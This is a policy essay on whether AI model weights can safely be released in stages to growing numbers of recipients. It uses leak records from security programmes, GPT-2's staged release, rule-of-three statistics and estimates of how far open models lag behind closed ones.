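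Leaks seem to depend more on the weakest recipients than on the size of the group. Microsoft traced its one confirmed leak to a single company, while most members have apparently kept its secrets for years. Strategic Cyber vetted its customers, but some attackers got the software through trial copies. MIT's screening questions failed once a single person was willing to lie or to send the program abroad.

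A recipient may leak even if it is careful and honest. Chinese members of MAPP, for example, may face legal pressure to share what they know, however good their security is. A developer that only inspected each recipient's computers could miss this pressure, which would affect every recipient in the country at once. The leak formula doesn't account for such shared risks.

The Chinese members may not be to blame for all three incidents. Only the DPTech case is confirmed, and investigators naturally look first at the members they already distrust.

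The value of what is shared also affects whether it leaks. Microsoft has sent out roughly 200 monthly batches of information since 2008, and only a few have drawn serious public suspicion. Two of these involved server software that thousands of organisations relied on and that state hackers badly wanted to break into. Leaks of less valuable flaws may have gone unnoticed, which would exaggerate the pattern. But the same pattern appeared with Cobalt Strike, which criminals went to great trouble to crack because it was so good, and with AI models, where LLaMA leaked within days and a less popular model lasted for months.

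The recipient threshold should vary with how much others want to steal the model. MAPP's record supports a threshold of 26 to 78 recipients. If that range is about right for an ordinary software flaw, the threshold should be lower for a model that states would pay spies to steal.

### Where the comparisons fail

Information about a software flaw loses most of its value once customers install the patch. Even without a leak, attackers can work out the flaw from the patch, so a leak from MAPP usually gives them a head start of no more than two weeks. That can be very damaging, but Microsoft can reasonably accept an occasional leak in return for better protection every month. Leaked model weights, by contrast, stay useful until people can freely download something better, and no later release disables them.

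Microsoft also has a way to punish leakers that most developers of weights lack. The threat of expulsion works because an expelled member loses next month's information. A recipient that already has a model's weights keeps them and loses only the chance to receive future models. That loss could still matter to a company that depends on having the newest model, but not to a disgruntled employee.

Cobalt Strike is closer to a model, since both are software that anyone can copy and run. But security companies learn to recognise old versions of Cobalt Strike, so criminals need a steady supply of new ones. Criminals also expose themselves each time they use it against somebody, unlike a person who asks a local model how to design a weapon.

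Someone who wanted to make the virus described in the bird flu papers would have needed a suitable laboratory, samples, experience with viruses and a way to avoid infecting themselves. This makes the papers less dangerous than a model that could attack computers directly, because its user would need only a computer. The difference is smaller for a model that could help make biological weapons, because its user would also need a laboratory. But a good enough model might answer questions when an experiment fails, which a paper can't do.

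The papers were also harder to keep secret than weights would be. Their most sensitive part was a short list of mutations, which a scientist could memorise and repeat in conversation. Weights can consist of a trillion numbers, too many to memorise, and a developer can limit how fast data leaves its network. Fouchier's fear that a group of more than ten could not keep the secret is therefore probably too pessimistic for weights.

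Each gun has to be made separately. If 1% of the people who downloaded the Liberator design had built it, they would have made about 1,000 unreliable pistols, each able to hurt one person at a time. A downloaded model works as soon as someone loads it onto suitable chips, and one user can run many copies.

The comparison with printed guns works better for what happened after the release. Strangers improved a poor first design for years without help from Defense Distributed. People who fine-tune a model can do the same, so a regulator that looked only at the first version released would underestimate the eventual risk. However, hobbyists could design a new gun from scratch, while few of them could train a leading model, so improvements to an open-weight model depend much more on the developer's original release.

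### Were the encryption controls futile?

Opponents of restrictions on weights often cite the fight over encryption. The Center for Data Innovation, in its reply to NTIA, argues that policymakers eventually found encryption controls impractical and counterproductive. Limiting legal distribution didn't keep the technology from bad actors, but it left Americans with weaker protection for their own data and prevented US companies from building strong encryption into their products. The Center expects the same results if the government restricts open models, especially as it can do little about models released abroad.

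In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Foreign criminals therefore did not need American ones. The US government substantially relaxed its export rules on encryption in January 2000.

But the controls did have an effect, mainly on ordinary users, who should have been the least concern. American companies sold weakened versions of their software abroad, including web browsers whose encryption used 40-bit keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message protected by one of these keys in eight days using his institute's computers. Anyone who cared enough could download PGP, but people who just used the browser they were given had weak protection.

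Controls on weights could have the same flaw. A hospital would obey a limit on recipients, while a criminal group would look for a leaked copy or a foreign model. This is a strong argument against restricting a model when people can already download a similarly capable one.

PGP's history is a weaker argument against restricting a model that is well ahead of anything available. The mathematics behind PGP had been public since the 1970s and one programmer could turn it into a working product, whereas no individual can build a leading AI model from a published paper. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, expected the cost of training such models to exceed $1 billion within a few years, and noted that published weights give a large head start to anyone unable or unwilling to pay. Restricting the weights could therefore delay even a determined and well-funded group, at least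 until another developer published a similar model.

PGP and AI models also differ in their benefits and harms. PGP's main purpose was to keep messages private, and a criminal who used it still had to commit the crime by other means. It may have helped some people avoid arrest, but it also protected a great many others, and the harm from each misuse was limited. A model that could guide someone through making a pandemic virus would add to what that person could do, and a single success might kill millions. It would be reasonable to publish PGP but restrict the model, even if the restriction sometimes failed, because a year's delay could give governments time to prepare vaccines and improve monitoring.

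Defenders of open models can answer that the same weights often serve both purposes. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers to protect patient records gets much the same benefit as someone who encrypts their email. Defenders can add that officials in the 1990s made alarming predictions about encryption too. Louis Freeh, then FBI director, told Congress that strong encryption without police access would devastate the fight against crime and terrorism. Strong encryption made some investigations harder, but police solved many cases in other ways.

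Freeh's mistake is a good reason to ask for evidence before restricting a particular model, such as tests of what its most dangerous fine-tuned version can do, though it doesn't mean that every warning is wrong. The bird flu board also worried about a catastrophe that never came, but it had a specific experiment to examine, and it changed its mind after looking at the revised papers.

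## Whether a small release can justify a larger one

The last premise behind a recipient threshold is that a developer can learn from a small release whether a larger one would be safe. A few recipients can show that a model is dangerous, but they reveal very little about whether thousands of others would safeguard its weights.

### GPT-2

The best-documented staged release of a language model is OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019. GPT-2 continues whatever text a person types. OpenAI trained it in four sizes and worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. As Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the company published the smallest version first and used the following nine months to study the risks of the others:

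| Date in 2019 | Version published | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | A paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

The final version came out on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019).

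OpenAI also gave four research partners early access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's fake news. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute tested how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning. OpenAI gave its partners the model, a secure interface for generating text, or both, so fewer than four may have received the weights.

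Partners that signed the sharing agreement couldn't pass the model on or use it commercially. They had to report on their research every four weeks and send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. OpenAI had to negotiate the details with each partner. Solaiman and colleagues suggest that it might be easier to vet participants once and then give them several models on the same terms. They also acknowledge that adding partners raises the risk of a premature release through hacks or leaks.

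Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of articles written by GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI said that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to publish the largest version. Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on material from four extremist ideologies and showed that it could produce propaganda for each. OpenAI's best detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's text, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a working detection system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

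OpenAI looked for misuse by watching online forums where people had organised disinformation campaigns and hate movements. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people with little technical understanding, and this had declined by mid-May. It found no direct misuse there. But it could not see what skilled state-backed groups were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

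OpenAI staged the GPT-2 release mainly by model size, so the release didn't test a recipient threshold. Each version went directly from a handful of parties to anyone who wanted to download it. OpenAI never gave the same version to, for example, 50 recipients and then 1,000.

The release provides some evidence on whether findings from one stage apply to the next. OpenAI found no significant difference in gender, racial or religious bias between the two largest versions. However, a detector trained on a smaller version's text was worse at recognising text from a larger version, although one trained on a larger version's text worked well on text from smaller ones. A defence built during an early stage may therefore fail at the next.

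It is hard to know how much the staging contributed to the lack of visible misuse. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and one outside group published a similar model, partly to show it was possible. Other developers had released larger models by November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. It expected staging to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate skills, since more capable ones could build their own model.

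### What a year without leaks proves

Suppose a developer gives its weights to a small group and nothing leaks for n recipient-years (50 recipients over two years make 100). By the leak formula, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n, where p is each recipient's chance of leaking the weights in a year. The highest leak rate that is still reasonably consistent with this record is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

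(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The 95% upper bound on the leak rate is therefore roughly p = 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 100 recipient-years without a leak, the chance that a given recipient leaks the weights in a year could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, 1,000 recipients would leak them about 30 times a year on average.

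To justify a tier of 1,000 with at most a 5% chance of a leak each year, the developer needs p to be no more than about 0.005%. Showing this by the rule of three takes about 58,000 recipient-years without a leak. The next table gives the figures for other tiers, and how long a trial with 50 recipients would have to run:

| Proposed tier | Leak-free recipient-years needed | Length of a trial with 50 recipients |
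|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,900 | 58 years |
| 100 | 5,800 | 117 years |
| 1,000 | 58,000 | about 1,200 years |
| 10,000 | 584,000 | about 11,700 years |

A tier of 50 recipients would have to go 58 years without a leak just to show that a tier of that size meets the 5% standard, and the model would be obsolete by then.

A defender of staged release could reasonably object that the rule of three starts from complete ignorance, whereas we know something about how organisations keep secrets. Microsoft's early-warning programme, for example, had one confirmed leak in roughly 1,530 member-years, or 0.065% per member per year. If model recipients behave like those firms, a developer could add its own 100 recipient-years without a leak to that record, which would lower the estimate to 0.061%. But nearly all the evidence would then come from outside the trial, and the trial itself would barely change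 the estimate.

The trial is also easy to pass. If p were 1%, about 200 times too high for a tier of 1,000, a group of 50 would still have a 60% chance of a year without a leak. A clean year can rule out gross carelessness, since at p = 10% the same group would almost certainly have leaked the weights.

These figures assume that the developer hears about every leak. It may not, since a spy who copies the weights has no reason to post them online. If the developer notices only half of the leaks, it needs about twice as many recipient-years, because some that seemed free of leaks were not.

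They also assume that later recipients resemble the first ones. A developer naturally starts with the laboratories it trusts most, so their record is weak evidence of how the hospitals and start-ups that would join next would behave. The developer could partly correct for this by choosing some of the first recipients at random from everyone who would qualify for the larger tier. That would make the sample more representative, but it would still be far too small.

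The same calculation applies to deliberate misuse by recipients, which is even harder to detect than a leak. Someone who runs the model on their own machines may leave no public trace, and OpenAI's monitoring of forums would have missed them.

### What a small tier can show

Small tiers are much better for finding flaws and dangerous capabilities. One research team was enough to show that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. That result applies however many people have the model, because anyone with the same weights and training material can do the same.

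Finding no problems is weaker evidence than finding one, because a small group can easily miss a flaw. Having more recipients helps, as does having recipients with different skills. A hospital may easily notice a flaw in how a model answers medical questions that a software company might miss.

It matters who chooses the recipients. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, so that a wider range of uses comes to light. A board could also reassure auditors who fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. OpenAI's agreement with its GPT-2 partners shows why auditors might worry, because the company promised to block papers only on safety grounds but also decided what counted as a safety ground.

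Much of this research doesn't require a copy of the weights. Cornell's surveys, for example, needed only text generated by GPT-2, which an interface could supply. A developer can learn many of the same things with fewer recipients by starting with an interface and giving out copies only for work that requires them.

A pause between stages also gives people time to prepare defences, provided the weights stay private. In 2022, Stability AI first offered the image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened. This left the company little time to learn from the hosted stage before other people had the model.

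### Marginal risk

Even a dangerous model may add little danger if people can already get something equivalent. NTIA's report to the president therefore considered marginal risk, the risk that widely available weights add to what closed models and other technologies already pose. NTIA set three conditions for a risk to count:

1. Wide availability of the weights has to make the risk larger than it would be if the same kind of model stayed closed.
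2. The risk has to be greater for dual-use foundation models than for other AI models and for technologies such as search engines.
3. The risk has to come from future open models, over and above those whose weights are already widely available.

Publishing the weights of a model that is good at finding security holes would fail the first condition if attackers could use the model just as easily through an API. It would fail the second if ordinary scanning software found the same holes, and the third if an equally good open model were already available. GPT-2's largest version arguably did not meet the third condition by November 2019, because larger models were already public.

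If a release grows from 50 recipients to 1,000, a regulator could ask the same questions about the extra 950, including what they could do with the weights that they can't already do with an API, existing software or an open model.

The third condition is easy to abuse. A developer could excuse almost any release by pointing to a rival that had already published something similar, and the rival could then do the same. NTIA says that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another. The condition is mainly useful for judging what a restriction would achieve.

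NTIA's warning that evidence for a restriction may come too late also applies to staged release. Most research uses models that developers have already released, so it provides only a baseline for judging a future model.

A small tier partly solves this problem, because researchers can study the actual weights before they are public. A closed release also partly solves it, because if a capability appears in closed models months before it appears in open ones, researchers can use that time to find out how dangerous it is and what defences would help.

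### How many months a restricted tier buys

The lag between closed and open models also limits how long a restriction is useful. Once someone publishes a comparable model, keeping the first one from the public achieves much less.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points on the index it uses to compare them, which combines many benchmarks. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap isn't shrinking steadily. Its 2024 study found much longer lags, of roughly 5 to 22 months depending on the task.

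A direct test is more useful than a general index for judging a specific danger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such tests for cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026) found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. According to the technology news site The Decoder, AISI warned that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

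Some evidence points to a longer lag. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it notes that the data are imperfect. If that is right, the four-month lag Epoch reports could be closer to eight months. The Decoder also reports that AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on writing software exploits, and that it did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

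So four to seven months is a reasonable range for cybersecurity, with more time for the hardest tasks. None of these figures measures the lag for biological weapons, which could be quite different.

A restricted tier buys this much time only if the weights don't leak first. Suppose the leak rate is 0.1% per recipient per year, which is within the range of estimates from Microsoft's programme. The table shows the average time until either the weights leak or a comparable open model appears:

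| Recipients | Comparable open model after 4 months | Comparable open model after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.0 months | 6.9 months |
| 1,000 | 3.4 months | 5.3 months |
| 10,000 | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |
| 1 million | 9 hours | 9 hours |

With 50 recipients, the useful period almost always ends when a rival model arrives. With 10,000, a leak usually ends it first, so its length hardly depends on whether the rival arrives after four months or seven. At this leak rate, NTIA's smaller figure of 10,000 recipients would give a useful period of about five weeks.

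These months are available only for a model near the frontier. Moonshot AI published Kimi K2.5 with open weights on 27 January 2026, and the model scored 148.2 on Epoch's index. Z.ai, another Chinese company, published GLM-5 on 11 February. It scored 146.6, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap heavily. If Moonshot had limited Kimi K2.5 to 50 recipients, the public would have had a roughly equivalent model 15 days later.

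The lag also depends on what developers decide to publish. If the companies behind the best open models started to restrict them, the lag would grow and each restriction would provide more time. A regulator can't assume they will do so, especially when many of them are outside its jurisdiction.

GPT-2's staged release took nine months, which is longer than almost all current estimates of the lag. A developer that copied the schedule today would probably finish after someone else had published a comparable model. It would do better to decide in advance what it wants to find out and which defences it is waiting for, and to plan the stages around both.

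### Tiers that use other criteria

Solaiman arranges releases along a gradient with six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. A fully open release also includes the model's other components, such as the training data. More open models are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but harder for the developer to control.

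The gradient describes well what outsiders can do, which a recipient count leaves out, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a release is safe. A small, harmless model with published training data counts as fully open, while a highly dangerous one whose developer withholds the data counts only as downloadable. Staging also fits awkwardly as a level of its own, because it is a process that can involve any of the other levels. Solaiman considers gated downloads an unreliable technical control, because approved researchers can share files or passwords with colleagues, but still a useful barrier.

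*Beyond Release* (Solaiman et al., 2025) presents a framework for assessing how easily people can use a model once it is available. It divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (such as interfaces and the skill required) and utility (such as which languages the model handles). It treats scale separately. As more people gain access, more can benefit or cause harm, and the developer finds it harder to spot misuse and intervene.

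This is close to the reasoning behind a recipient threshold, but it also shows why a fixed number would become outdated. Somebody could build a simple interface that lets people with no technical training use an open model, and the developer's list of recipients would not change. Solaiman and colleagues also warn that choosing recipients by their expertise may exclude people who would have made unforeseen contributions.

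*Beyond the Binary*, by contrast, bases its tiers on safety. Özcan and colleagues would allow open release for most models. If a leading model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. They compare this to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which vets the people who use its data. Other researchers could work in a sandbox. Some models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

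A developer could support a release with a safety case, which sets out precise claims about a model's safety with the evidence and arguments for each. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. A year without incidents in a small tier would be only a minor piece of evidence, given the rule of three.

This scheme lacks agreed thresholds. Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes to develop them, but note that the institutes have different priorities. The scheme also sets no limit on the number of credentialed researchers. Among a hundred thousand of them, some would have their laptops stolen, which could leak the weights. Demonstrated safety is a better criterion than recipient count for deciding whether to make weights public, but a developer still needs the count to estimate the chance of a leak from a restricted tier.

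### What developers do now

Developers mostly choose between open and closed release one model at a time, as two examples from Epoch AI's data illustrate. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8 on the index. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scores 150.0, through an API. Google DeepMind offers Gemini 3.1 Pro through an API but published the weights of Gemma 4 31B with restrictions on use.

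Some companies have become less open with their strongest models. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in 2025 but released Muse Spark through an API in April 2026. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models but released Qwen 3.6 Plus through an API. Moonshot AI, however, published the weights of Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with no restrictions on use. None of these releases began with a limited number of recipients that the developer planned to increase.

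Safety testing before release varies just as much. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues noted that OpenAI had delayed its open-weight model over safety concerns, that Meta had released Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and that Mistral AI had published a framework for moderating inputs but nothing on testing for dangerous capabilities.

One company can therefore restrict a model while another publishes something similar. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as a closed model, with a warning that it might help people make biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Six days later DeepSeek published an updated R1 with open weights. Özcan and colleagues say R1 outperformed Opus 4 on a set of general benchmarks. Epoch AI scores R1 slightly lower, at 142.2 against 143.4 for Opus 4, a difference well within the margin of error. Similar general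 scores don't prove that the two models were equally dangerous, but nobody had a common test that would have shown whether they were.

### Access that a developer can withdraw

In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its risk framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the company plans to widen access to the full capabilities over time.

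This is a staged release by number of users. The testers use a service that OpenAI controls, so the company can shrink the group if a problem appears. It couldn't do that if the testers had copies of the weights.

A month without incidents among Astra's testers is still weak evidence about a much larger group, but a mistake does less harm. Some harm can remain after a tester loses access, because a tester who has used the model to find a security hole in a bank's software keeps that knowledge.

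For a model with dangerous capabilities, it makes sense to widen access to a service before giving anyone the weights. The developer would see how people use the model and could fix problems as they appeared. But this wouldn't show how well recipients would protect a copy of the weights, or what they would do with it when nobody was watching, so releasing the weights needs separate evidence.

### When to move up a tier

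Suppose a developer has given its weights to 50 recipients and wants to add 950 more. A year without incidents isn't enough to justify the expansion. An independent team should first fine-tune the model to be as dangerous as possible and compare the result with what the new recipients could already get. If an open model of similar ability exists, the comparison should cover the specific danger, because a model can match another on general benchmarks and still be far worse at writing exploits.

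Before sending out more copies, the developer should also fix any serious flaws that the first 50 recipients have found. Those recipients will still have the old version, so the fix helps only if honest users want the flaw fixed. If someone has discovered a dangerous capability that the developer can't remove, the developer should stop expanding the release.

Evidence about whether a larger release would leak has to come from the new recipients' security. To keep the chance of a leak below 5% a year with 1,000 recipients, the leak rate per recipient must be about 13 times lower than the rate implied by the one confirmed leak from Microsoft's security firms. If the weights need to stay private for only four months, it must still be about four times lower. Few groups of 950 organisations could credibly claim a rate that low if each keeps its own copy. They might if they all used a handful of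 well-protected hosts, but then many of them would no longer need to be recipients.

The developer should have a reason to give the extra recipients copies of the weights instead of access to a service. It should also name in advance the results that would make it stop, so that it can't explain them away once customers are waiting. A neutral board could hold it to that commitment.

These conditions are easiest to meet when the model adds very little danger, but then the developer could publish the weights. When the model adds a great deal of danger, no trial of realistic size could show that giving it to 1,000 recipients is safe. A middle tier makes most sense when the danger is temporary. For example, if a model finds security holes that software companies are already patching, the developer could give it to 50 of those companies first, add others as the patches go out, and publish the weights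 once customers have installed the patches.
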